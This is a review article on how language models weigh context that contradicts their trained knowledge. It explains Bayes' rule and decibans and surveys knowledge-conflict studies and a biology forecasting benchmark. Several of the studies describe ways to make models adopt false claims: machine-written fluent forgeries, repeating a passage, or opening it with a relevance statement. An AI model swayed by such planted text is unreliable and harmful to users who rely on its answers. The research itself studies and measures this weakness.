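# Do language models update appropriately on contradicting scientific evidence?

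## What it means to update appropriately

A large language model is a program trained to predict text, using a very large collection of writing that includes a good deal of science. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it. The information it can give from these alone, without consulting a document, is its parametric knowledge. Scientists now give these models new trial reports, datasets and papers, some of which contradict what the models learned in training. How far a model should revise its answer depends on how good the new evidence is and on the model's prior, which is the probability it gave each possible answer before it received that evidence.

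"Belief" here means the probability a model gives to a claim, whether the model states it or an experimenter infers it from the model's choices. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) adopt this simplification in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* because it makes belief measurable, but they concede that belief in the ordinary sense is richer than one number.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

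A model's context is the text or data it is given for the current task, including the question, any documents the user supplies, and the conversation so far. Much of it can come from retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the context before the model answers. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters, so a model with a new paper in its context still has the older knowledge stored in them. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) conclude in their survey, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, that conflict between context and stored knowledge is inevitable, and they distinguish three kinds of knowledge conflict.

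In the first, context contradicts memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives two simple examples. A model trained before the summer of 2026 has learned that Argentina are football's world champions, and a user tells it that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. The model should accept the correction. If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, the model should keep what it knows. The two prompts have the same form, so the right response depends only on whether the new claim is true. Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts mainly to outdated memories and to misinformation in the documents. Research adds a harder case, in which a new study disagrees with older ones and nobody yet knows which is right.

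Documents can also contradict each other. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts these conflicts into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. The type matters because some conflicts involve a false report, but two papers that describe something at different levels of detail may both be right. Across 5,781 test items and seven models, the study found a consistent bias towards evidence that came earlier in the context, even though the order of evidence has no bearing on its credibility.

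A model's memory can also contradict itself because its training texts disagree, so the model may answer the same question differently when it is reworded. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identifies only two notable earlier studies of this kind of conflict. Such conflict makes updates hard to measure, since the model may have no single prior to start from. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) addressed this by counting a model as holding a belief only if it took the same position under every rewording of the question and also rejected the opposite position.

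### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard account of how far a belief should move is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A factor of 1 leaves the claim's odds unchanged, and a factor below 1 lowers them.

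*The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), written during the Second World War and classified for decades, explains the rule to codebreakers using the example of a man who has died in his bed. Suppose, using figures Turing himself considered inaccurate, that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two in three of those die in bed, compared with one in four of the others. The death in bed is then 2/3 ÷ 1/4, or about 2.7, times as probable if the man's heart failed. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and each further clue multiplies the odds by another factor. Turing worked with logarithms because they can be added, which is easier than multiplying many factors. The weight of evidence in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor, so ten decibans multiply the odds by ten and three roughly double them. The death in bed contributes 4.3 decibans,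 a father who died the same way 3.8, and a bedroom on the ground floor 10, for a total of 18.1.

The addition is valid only if the clues are independent, which Turing took to mean that once we know whether the theory is true, knowing one clue doesn't make another more or less likely. Two newspaper stories about the same trial are far from independent in this sense.

Decibans also let an experimenter compare how two models treat the same evidence, even if the models began with different priors. A move from 5% to 46% and a move from 50% to 94% look quite different as percentages, yet both are updates of 12 decibans.

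### A drug trial worked through

Suppose a model is 95% sure that a drug has no effect, then reads that a trial found one. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one if it doesn't (its false-positive rate). The Bayes factor is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so the odds of an effect rise from 1:19 to 16:19, and the model's belief in an effect rises from 5% to about 46%.

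So a respectable positive trial should leave this model leaning slightly towards "no effect". If a second, independent trial of the same design is also positive, the odds multiply by 16 again and belief in the effect rises to about 93%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argue more generally that replication makes a finding more likely to be true. They also cite a survey of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases, each studied three or more times, of which only six replicated consistently.

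The calculation so far assumes that the trial was reported without bias. Turing advised always allowing for theories that nobody has yet suggested, and one such theory is that the report would have been positive whether or not the drug worked. Investigators can try several outcomes and publish only the one that worked, or drop patients who weaken the result. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) represents this bias by *u*, the share of would-be negative analyses that researchers nonetheless present as findings. With *u* at 30%, the chance of a positive report is 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.86 if the drug works and 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.335 if it does not. *Correction* (Ioannidis, 2022) restored a bracket missing from one of these formulas. The Bayes factor falls from 16 to about 2.6, and belief that the drug works rises only to about 12%.

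| What the model reads | Bayes factor | Decibans | Belief in an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| One positive trial | 16 | 12.0 | 46% |
| Two independent positive trials | 256 | 24.1 | 93% |
| One positive and one negative trial | 3.4 | 5.3 | 15% |
| One negative trial | 0.21 | −6.8 | 1% |
| One positive trial, with a 30% chance of a positive report regardless | 2.6 | 4.1 | 12% |

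The result depends almost entirely on the 30% figure, which is an assumption. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a reply to Ioannidis, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suppose, but objected that his model severely reduces the value of any study, including meta-analyses. The arithmetic supports their objection, since with *u* at 30%, even a trial with perfect power and no false positives has a Bayes factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.30, about 3.3, which would raise our model's probability to at most 15%. A reader who suspects every paper equally can hardly learn from any one of them. The discount has to depend on the particular trial, such as whether its authors specified the outcome in advance.

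The figure of 16 is the ratio of power to false-positive rate, which *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) derives as the right measure when all one knows is that the result was statistically significant. A model that goes only by the word "significant" misses most of what it needs, including the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) and the study's power. Under reasonable assumptions, a p-value of exactly 0.05 is worth at most about 2.5 to 1, which would move our model to under 12%. By the same formula, a p-value of 0.001 could be worth as much as 53 to 1, enough to move it to 74%. Low power also weakens the evidence, so a significant result at 25% power has a factor of only 5.

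### Why a changed answer settles little

Many experiments on knowledge conflict record whether the model changed its answer. The drug example shows why this is a poor test of updating. A model that moves from 5% to 46% after a good trial has updated correctly, but it will still answer no to a yes-or-no question. A model that started at 49% would switch to yes after even a very weak positive report, and that could be the right response.

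A model can be right to keep doubting a claim even after a real study reports a statistically significant result in its favor. Ioannidis describes a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a significant result makes a given variant 12 times more likely to be one of the ten, which raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to only about 12 in 10,000. A model that reads such a paper should therefore continue to doubt the link rather than adopt the paper's conclusion.

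Even a stated probability doesn't show how far new evidence should move it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a belief predicts now from its weight, the number of new observations it is worth. Someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias expects heads next with probability 0.5 after seeing either one head in two tosses or twenty in forty. One more head raises that to 0.60 in the first case and 0.51 in the second. The researchers gave nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the results of 64 coin tosses, then added new tosses and measured how far the predictions moved. The 64 tosses should count as 64 however they are presented. As a written-out sequence they counted as 20 to 53, depending on the model, and as a summary of the totals they counted as 9 to 151. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When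 the models first reasoned in writing and put the counts into the context, the tosses counted as 58 to 67 in either form.

This is a toy problem, but it has an exact right answer, which medical questions seldom have. It suggests that a model's resistance to new evidence may come as much from the format of the old evidence as from its amount.

### Three failures to look for

Underreaction is changing a belief by less than the evidence justifies, and overreaction is changing it by more. In the drug example, the good trial justifies an update of 12 decibans. A model that goes from 5% to 10% after reading it has moved only about 3 decibans, while a jump to 90% is an update of about 22, which would be right for nearly two such trials. Igoe and colleagues measured updates in decibans on biological hypotheses and found overreaction in every model they tested, to very different degrees.

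Underreacting to new data and overreacting to it can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tries to explain why giving models background information improved their choice of experiments only a little. Either the models relied too heavily on the background and neglected the data, or they relied too heavily on the data and neglected the background. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs at each step and applied a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A rational agent may know that its belief is more likely to fall than to rise, but the average change it expects, weighted by the probability of each possible result, must be zero. In the drug example, before the trial reports, there is about a 9% chance that belief will rise to 46% and about a 91% chance that it will fall to 1%, and the weighted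 average is the 5% we began with. A model whose beliefs regularly rise sharply and then fall back is overreacting.

The remaining failure is to give sound and unsound evidence the same weight, which average results can conceal. Suppose a model moves 8 decibans for any positive trial, when sound trials warrant 12 and biased ones 4. Over a mixture of the two, its updates are about the right size on average, so it appears neither to underreact nor to overreact. Yet it arrives at 25% whichever kind of trial it sees, which is much too low after the sound trial and twice as high as it should be after the biased one. An experimenter can detect this only by deliberately varying the quality of the evidence.

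*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tests three qualities separately: the source's track record, the completeness of the evidence, and whether several reports rest on different original records or on one shared record. In one comparison, two sources disagree, and the experimenters swap which source has the better verified history without changing either claim. A model that accounts for reliability should shift towards the claim whose source now has the better history. The check on shared records matters just as much in science, where a model that counts a second write-up of one trial as a second trial will move its estimate to 93% when it should have stayed at 46%.

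A model can fail to update appropriately because it misjudges how reliable a source is, or because it judges the source correctly and then doesn't use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating these two failures. Better information about the source could fix the first, but it would do little for a model that already knows the source is poor and follows it anyway.

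### Believing a claim and reporting a document

All of this assumes that the user wants to know what is true, but often the user wants to know what a document says. If a trial found that a drug had an effect, a model asked "What did this trial find?" should report that effect even if it thinks the trial is worthless, because answering from its own knowledge would misreport the paper. The model should update when asked "Does the drug work?", because then the user is asking about the drug itself.

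Sun and colleagues built their experiments around this difference. They give a model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, then ask it to copy out a sentence, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or set out both views. One passage explains the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, as the result of a dance party. If the task is to extract the passage's explanation, the dance party is the correct answer. They class literature review as a task that needs both memory and the supplied text, because the model has to combine background knowledge with papers published after its training ended.

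Models distinguish between answering from a document and answering from their own knowledge when the user spells out which one they want. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 100 factual questions, each paired with a document that gave a wrong answer. When told to use only the document, the models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed the same documents in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. An experiment that instructs a model to answer from the passage therefore measures obedience and reading comprehension, and a high score on it is not evidence of gullibility. If the instruction is vague, the result is hard to interpret.

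*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposes that when a request could be asking for either what the model remembers or what a document says, the model should notice the conflict, identify exactly where the two disagree and give both answers. This is a sensible minimum, because it keeps the model from choosing one without telling the reader. It is probably not enough for scientific evidence. The reply "the trial reports an effect, but earlier knowledge suggests none" would be equally accurate whether belief in the effect should now be 12% or 46%, and a reader deciding whether to pay for another trial needs to know which.

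## Answering questions when a passage contradicts the model's memory

In the standard experiment on conflicts between context and memory, researchers ask a model a factual question and record its unaided answer. They then ask again, adding a passage that gives a different answer, and count how often the model follows the passage and how often it keeps its own answer. Many teams report the memorization ratio, which is the share of remembered answers among all answers that match either memory or the passage. The ratio excludes answers that match neither, and some experiments produce many of these.

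For several years, some teams running this experiment reported that models ignored the passage, while others reported that models would accept almost anything in it. These results seemed incompatible, but much of the difference comes from how each team wrote its passages and what it told the model to do with them.

### Swapped names and fluent forgeries

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) tested models on genuine passages in which software had replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The team counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. After the swap, a model trained on general search questions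 gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. The model trained on search questions rarely gave the substituted name more than half the time, and many answers matched neither name.

These were versions of T5, an older Google model, that the team had trained further for this task, and their behavior depended largely on that training. They learned to ignore passages when the ones used in training were less relevant to the questions, and to rely on them when they always contained the answer. This is reasonable, since a reader whose sources are usually useless should discount the next one. The behavior was also easy to change. Adding swapped passages to the training data reduced the memorization ratio on familiar questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

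Random swaps can also produce nonsense. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) cites a case in which the software swapped in "Heartbreak Hotel" as the team that the Lions played on Thanksgiving. Rejecting this answer is little evidence that a model relies too much on its memory.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that simply swapping a wrong answer into a passage makes the forgery too easy to detect. When a passage called London the capital of the USA but later mentioned the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." So they had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. In one, Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and the supporting details include a government website and a royal palace. To check that each model's belief was reasonably firm, they also showed the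 model a passage supporting its own answer and dropped the question if the answer changed.

The models often kept their own answers when the passages had swapped names, even though they were instructed to use the passage, but mostly gave the passage's answer when the passages were fluent. The team then mixed passages that supported the remembered answer with passages that contradicted it. The table shows the memorization ratio for three of the eight models on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works.

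| Passages supporting memory | Passages contradicting it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

Xie and colleagues describe the jump that follows a single supporting passage as strong confirmation bias. Bayes' rule is more lenient.

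Two equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out, so they should leave belief where it was before. In this set, the remembered answer was always the starting point, so an ideal reasoner that gives its most probable answer would keep it every time. By this standard, ChatGPT, at 43%, changed its answer too often.

Other results are harder to justify. Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% of the time when the contradicting passage came first. When the same model was given only an irrelevant passage, 92% of its answers were irrelevant. Such a passage has a Bayes factor of 1, so it should not have changed the model's answers.

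### Genuine documents that correct a wrong answer

People usually add documents to a prompt because the model may be wrong, whereas Longpre and colleagues replaced correct answers with false ones. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) instead collected questions that a model had answered incorrectly and gave it a genuine document containing the right answer. In one example, the model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the correct answer in the document was cholera.

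Models kept their remembered wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Llama2-7B reached the correct answer 77% of the time on average. In 21% of cases it switched to a different wrong answer, so it misread the document about thirteen times as often as it ignored it.

Models rarely kept their wrong answer, but they were more likely to do so when it appeared somewhere in the document. For example, one model answered that Beyoncé headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, and it kept that answer when given a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. The wrong answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of the cases where Llama2-7B kept it, compared with 5% to 28% of all conflicts. Kortukov and colleagues tested whether this was the cause by adding the model's wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text".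 On one question set, this raised the share of retained answers from 1.4% to 12.5%.

This could matter a good deal for science, because a paper that overturns a finding nearly always describes the finding first. However, the experiment doesn't test such papers, and it assumes every document is relevant and correct, which excludes outdated ones. It also selects questions the model got wrong, where its beliefs may already have been weak.

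### How wrong the passage is, and how sure the model is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) took 1,294 questions with pages that answer them and varied the size of the error in those pages. They changed the answers by set amounts, multiplying drug doses, sports records and figures in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10. For the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, the reference page gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page. It kept its answer when the altered page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched to the correct 30 mg when shown it, and also to 45 mg, which is 50% above the correct maximum.

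Over the whole set, when the model was right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o followed the page 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31% of the time. When the page was right and the model was wrong, both followed the page in about 90% of cases, so Claude Opus resisted errors more often than GPT-4o but accepted corrections almost as readily.

Models followed a page less often when its figure was further from their unaided answer and when they were more confident in that answer, as measured by the probability they gave to its words. Both tendencies are in the direction Bayes' rule requires, because an extreme claim is less likely to begin with and a firm belief takes more evidence to overturn. But the effect of confidence was modest. Each additional 10 percentage points of confidence reduced the chance of following the page by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points. The confidence was also poorly founded.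 On drug doses, GPT-4o gave its unaided answers an average probability of 82%, but only 58% of them were correct.

The 61% figure reflects less badly on the model than it seems to. The standard prompt told the model to use the retrieved text to answer the question, and GPT-4 followed the text less when the researchers invited it to use reasonable judgement instead. The model also had good reason to defer to the text, since GPT-4o answered only 47% of the questions correctly without it, and a medical reference work is usually much more reliable than that. The model had no way of knowing that ten of the eleven versions of each numerical page in *ClashEval* contain an error. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates don't describe ordinary use.

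They also tried a simple repair, which was to keep the model's unaided answer when the model was relatively more confident in it than in the answer it gave after reading the page. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer also rose, from 2% to 8.5%. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about which source to trust that was not fully reflected in its answers.

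### What makes one web page beat another

A fact such as a maximum dose can be looked up, but real web pages disagree on questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used questions of this kind. They showed a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which answer it gave. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, in both orders, and calculated its win rate as the share of comparisons in which the model gave the answer it supported.

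How closely a paragraph matched the question predicted its win rate in every model except GPT-4. Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary did not predict win rate. The researchers then edited the paragraphs to test for causal effects, adding "Thanks for reading!" as a neutral comparison. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, either had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Opening the paragraph with a sentence saying it was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

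A careful reader might well ignore the added references too, because another model wrote the edits and they left the paragraph no better supported than before. The models' response to the announcement is not defensible, because the announcement contains no evidence. The models also could not see a page's address or publication date, so they had little basis for judging the source. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was on a scale of 1 to 5, the ratings bore little relation to the win rates. Models are therefore poor at reporting what persuades them. The models tested were from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

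### Why the results differ

Differences in task explain much of the early disagreement. Sun and colleagues tested the same conflicts on each of the tasks described earlier. Conflict made little difference when models had to copy out a sentence. When they had to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory, and the score of GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model from OpenAI, fell by about 31 percentage points on implausible passages. When asked to answer from memory alone, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage it was shown agreed with its memory, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible.

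So memory affected answers that should have come from the passage, and the passage affected answers that should have come from memory. The plausible contradictions came from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer, so the passage was often defensible and the fall to 33.7% does not measure gullibility. GPT-5.2's error was failing to answer from memory when told to. If a scientist gives a model a new paper and asks what researchers believed before it was published, the paper could alter the model's answer.

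Sun and colleagues also compared two ways of strengthening a passage. One added an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model's view, and the other repeated the passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation. Repetition increased reliance on the passage at least as much as the explanation did, although repeating a passage adds no evidence.

Jeripity Venkata proposes a more general account, with three conditions that predict which source a model will follow. If the model sees only a document, the result depends on the document's coherence. If the document competes with the model's own answer, the result depends on how well the model knows the fact. If the task specifies a source, the model follows that source. The large effect of explicit instructions, described earlier, supports the third condition, but the first two need more scrutiny.

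The argument that models follow coherent passages more often starts from a contrast between the two early studies. Jeripity Venkata reports that the seven models tested by Longpre and colleagues ignored the document about 47% of the time, but that figure is not in their paper, which gives separate maximums of 20% and 75%. The 96% he gives for Xie and colleagues matches ChatGPT's result on one question set with two contradicting passages. He did not vary coherence himself. Better support comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested more and less coherent passages on the same models, and from Fouilhé and colleagues, who replaced a one-sentence falsehood with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words). All 31 of their models then followed the context more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

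A simpler explanation than coherence may be that models follow a text unless something in it points back to the old answer, as the mention of the Washington Monument did. Jeripity Venkata's own documents were bare assertions, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", yet when they appeared alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed them 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. A single unsupported sentence did as well as Xie and colleagues' elaborate forgeries.

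To test the second condition, Jeripity Venkata had each model answer first, then told it that a new source disagreed. Claude now followed the false statement 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. GPT-5.5 followed it on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 71% of those about famous ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. (The paper's discussion of safety mistakenly gives the 95% figure for famous subjects.) This difference is roughly what we should expect if models have stronger priors about subjects that appeared more often in their training data. But the new prompt also announced a disagreement, which the original prompt did not, so the models may have become more careful because of that warning rather than because they had answered first.

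Two of the five models also fit the account poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the document's claim almost regardless of how famous the subject was, even after committing to an answer. Llama 4 Maverick resisted more on famous subjects even when it saw only the document, although the account predicts no such pattern in that case. Some of that resistance was sensible, since one false statement named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

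The results hardest to explain with any simple set of conditions come from Fouilhé and colleagues. They gave models the same false statement about a country's capital and varied only the wording of the question. With an ordinary question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never gave the remembered capital. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is", it gave the remembered capital 95% of the time.

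Irrelevant text had large effects too. Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, followed the false statement 29% of the time, but 93% of the time when the researchers inserted a paragraph about plant cells before the question. The same paragraph made some other models less likely to follow the statement, by up to 39 percentage points. These models completed raw text without the usual chat format, so the exact figures may not carry over to chatbots. Still, a team that tests only one wording can easily mistake an effect of the prompt for a property of the model. The three conditions help in deciding which experiments to compare, but they don't yet predict what a given model will do.

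### Attention heads that carry memory and context

Some researchers have looked inside models for the parts that determine whether an answer comes from memory or context. A language model processes text in layers, and most layers contain several attention heads, small components that each bring information from earlier words to the current one. An influential earlier proposal divided the important heads into memory heads, which promote the remembered answer, and context heads, which promote the answer in the text. If each head had only one of these roles, switching off one group would make the model rely on the other source.

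Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can favor the model's memory in one conflict and the supplied text in another. They worked mainly with Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and questions about capital cities. They set one head's output to zero at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Using a single false sentence as the conflicting text, they picked out the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer. When they repeated the test with a full, coherent passage, removing two of the four had the opposite effect. Removing one of those two raised the probability of the false answer by 13 percentage points with the single sentence and lowered it by 17 with the passage.

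Switching off several heads together was also unreliable. With a coherent false passage, the probability of the remembered answer was 3%. Switching off the most useful head raised it to 12% and switching off the top three raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 14%. Li and colleagues' explanation is that switching off an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently from how they did when tested alone.

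Their remedy, Just Run Twice, first selects a few heads that help under every type of conflict tested. It runs the model once without changes and records those heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them during a second run. Recording the outputs before changing anything keeps earlier changes from distorting them. The method could almost completely reverse the model's preference for the text, even when the false passage was coherent. *Where Knowledge Collides*, which studies contradictions within a model's memory, likewise found that this method needed only a few heads, while other ways of choosing and altering heads could need more for similar results. The number of heads that appear responsible for a conflict therefore depends partly on the method used to find them.

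These methods push a model towards its memory or towards the text without making it weigh the evidence, so someone else has to know in advance which is right.

### What one-line facts leave out

Most of these experiments use settled facts, so a passage about them is either right or wrong. A trial report can be accurate and still mislead because its result arose by chance, and readers can judge that risk from the sample size, method and error bars. A sentence naming a film's director includes no such information. A model's response to it can depend only on its memory and on how the claim is presented, so the large effects of fluency, repetition and wording are not surprising.

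The aspartame question comes closest to real scientific evidence. One of its paragraphs cites an observational study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer among heavy consumers of artificial sweeteners, and another objects that such a study can't show that the sweetener caused the cancer. A careful reader might become slightly more concerned, but the models Wan and colleagues tested had to answer yes or no, using only the text.

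These experiments can show that a model updated when it shouldn't have, such as after someone reversed the order of two passages or added an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells. But they can't measure whether it updated by the right amount, because no one can calculate a Bayes factor for a bare assertion. A model could get a perfect score on every one of these experiments even if it gave a trial of 40 patients the same weight as a trial of 40,000.

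## Judging hypotheses from a series of biological experiments

Results from real experiments allow a stricter test than one-line facts do. Igoe and colleagues, mostly at the company Edison Scientific, used published results to build EDB-Bio, a test in which a model reads up to 16 findings related to a biological hypothesis and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Whether the hypothesis counts as true depends on an experiment the model isn't shown, so researchers can check across many hypotheses whether updates of a given size were justified.

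### Three fields and a hidden result

The test covers three fields, each with 32,000 hypotheses for training models and 2,000 for testing them. Two of the fields use cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing. The cells here come mostly from cancers.

| Field | Hypothesis | Hidden result that makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Drug response | A drug raises (or lowers) the activity of a gene in a cell line | A statistically significant change in that direction, of more than 41% up or 29% down |
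| Gene dependency | A cell line needs a gene in order to grow | Disabling the gene harms growth at least half as much as disabling a typical essential gene |
| Genetic association | A DNA variant raises (or lowers) a trait | An association in that direction with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The findings come from the same databases as the hidden results, and biologists ranked the types of findings by relevance. For drug response, they ranked findings about the same drug in another cell line highest and findings about an unrelated drug in an unrelated cell line lowest. The researchers aimed for about 60% related findings and 40% irrelevant ones. They also varied how many findings were conclusive, so a good forecaster should become confident about some hypotheses and stay unsure about others.

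Calling a hypothesis "true" means only that the result of one experiment crossed a threshold. In one gene-dependency question, two similar cell lines scored −0.25 and −0.45, and the hypothesis counted as true only if the score was −0.5 or lower. Even an excellent biologist would misjudge some of these hypotheses, so a perfect score is not achievable.

### One hypothesis, seven findings

One drug-response question asks whether belumosudil, a drug for graft-versus-host disease, lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in HCT15, a bowel cancer cell line. The model can read seven findings about SGMS2, in this order:

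| | Drug | Cells | Change in SGMS2 | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated drug | Pancreas | +8% | No |
| 2 | Unrelated drug | Nervous system | +22% | No |
| 3 | Belumosudil | Lung | +78% | Yes, overwhelmingly |
| 4 | Artesunate, labelled "same mechanism" | Skin | +15% | No |
| 5 | Unrelated drug | Breast | +19% | No |
| 6 | Belumosudil | Bowel (a different line) | +11% | Yes, barely |
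| 7 | Adenosine | HCT15 | +10% | No |

The first two findings should barely change the estimate. The third should lower it, because belumosudil strongly raised the gene's activity in lung cells. How much lower depends on how often a drug has the same effect in different tissues. The sixth should lower the estimate somewhat further, because it shows a small effect in the same direction in a more similar cell line. The other findings provide little further evidence.

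To track how a model's estimate changes, the researchers first ask for one with no findings, then start a new prompt with the first finding, another with the first two, and so on. Each prompt leaves out the model's earlier estimates. For this question, they published one model's final answer, from a version of Ibis0 that they had trained. The model gave the hypothesis a 20% chance, and its reasoning included the fact that belumosudil had raised SGMS2 in both other cell lines. In the hidden experiment, the drug raised the gene's activity by 47%, so the hypothesis was false.

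### Good rankings, poor probabilities

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all hypotheses. The outcome is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. Answering 20% for the false belumosudil hypothesis scores 0.2² = 0.04. If the hypothesis had been true, the same answer would have scored 0.8² = 0.64. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

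A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true hypothesis than to a randomly chosen false one. It depends only on the order of the probabilities, and guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model states and how often hypotheses given that probability turn out to be true.

| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score after rescaling |
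|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.310 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.270 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.033 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 | 0.171 |

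The researchers queried GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort in the summer of 2026. Both models rated a true hypothesis as more likely than a false one about three times in four. Yet their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get, and the 95% intervals for both scores lie entirely above that value. The one clear exception was Claude Opus 5's score of 0.202 on genetic associations.

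The models could rank hypotheses well but still score badly because their probabilities were mostly too low. Hypotheses turned out to be true much more often than the models estimated.

### The base rate the models did not know

Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half were true, but did not state this in the standard prompt. In the original data, only about 9% of drug-response measurements show a significant change, and 9.7% of gene and cell line pairs are dependencies. A model that starts from these rates would expect too few of the test hypotheses to be true, even though the rates are reasonable expectations about biology.

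The resulting error can be large. A forecaster that knows only the 9% rate, and so answers 9% every time, scores (0.91² + 0.09²) ÷ 2 = 0.42. Starting from 9% instead of 50% also lowers every later estimate by 10 decibans, so a hypothesis that should get 80% gets 28%. The constant 50% forecast looks strong partly because it uses the one fact that the models lacked, which is that half of the hypotheses are true.

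The differences between fields fit this explanation. The catalog of genetic associations consists mostly of positive results, so there is less basis for a model to predict a negative one. Calibration errors for genetic associations were 0.18 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.08 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 in the other two fields.

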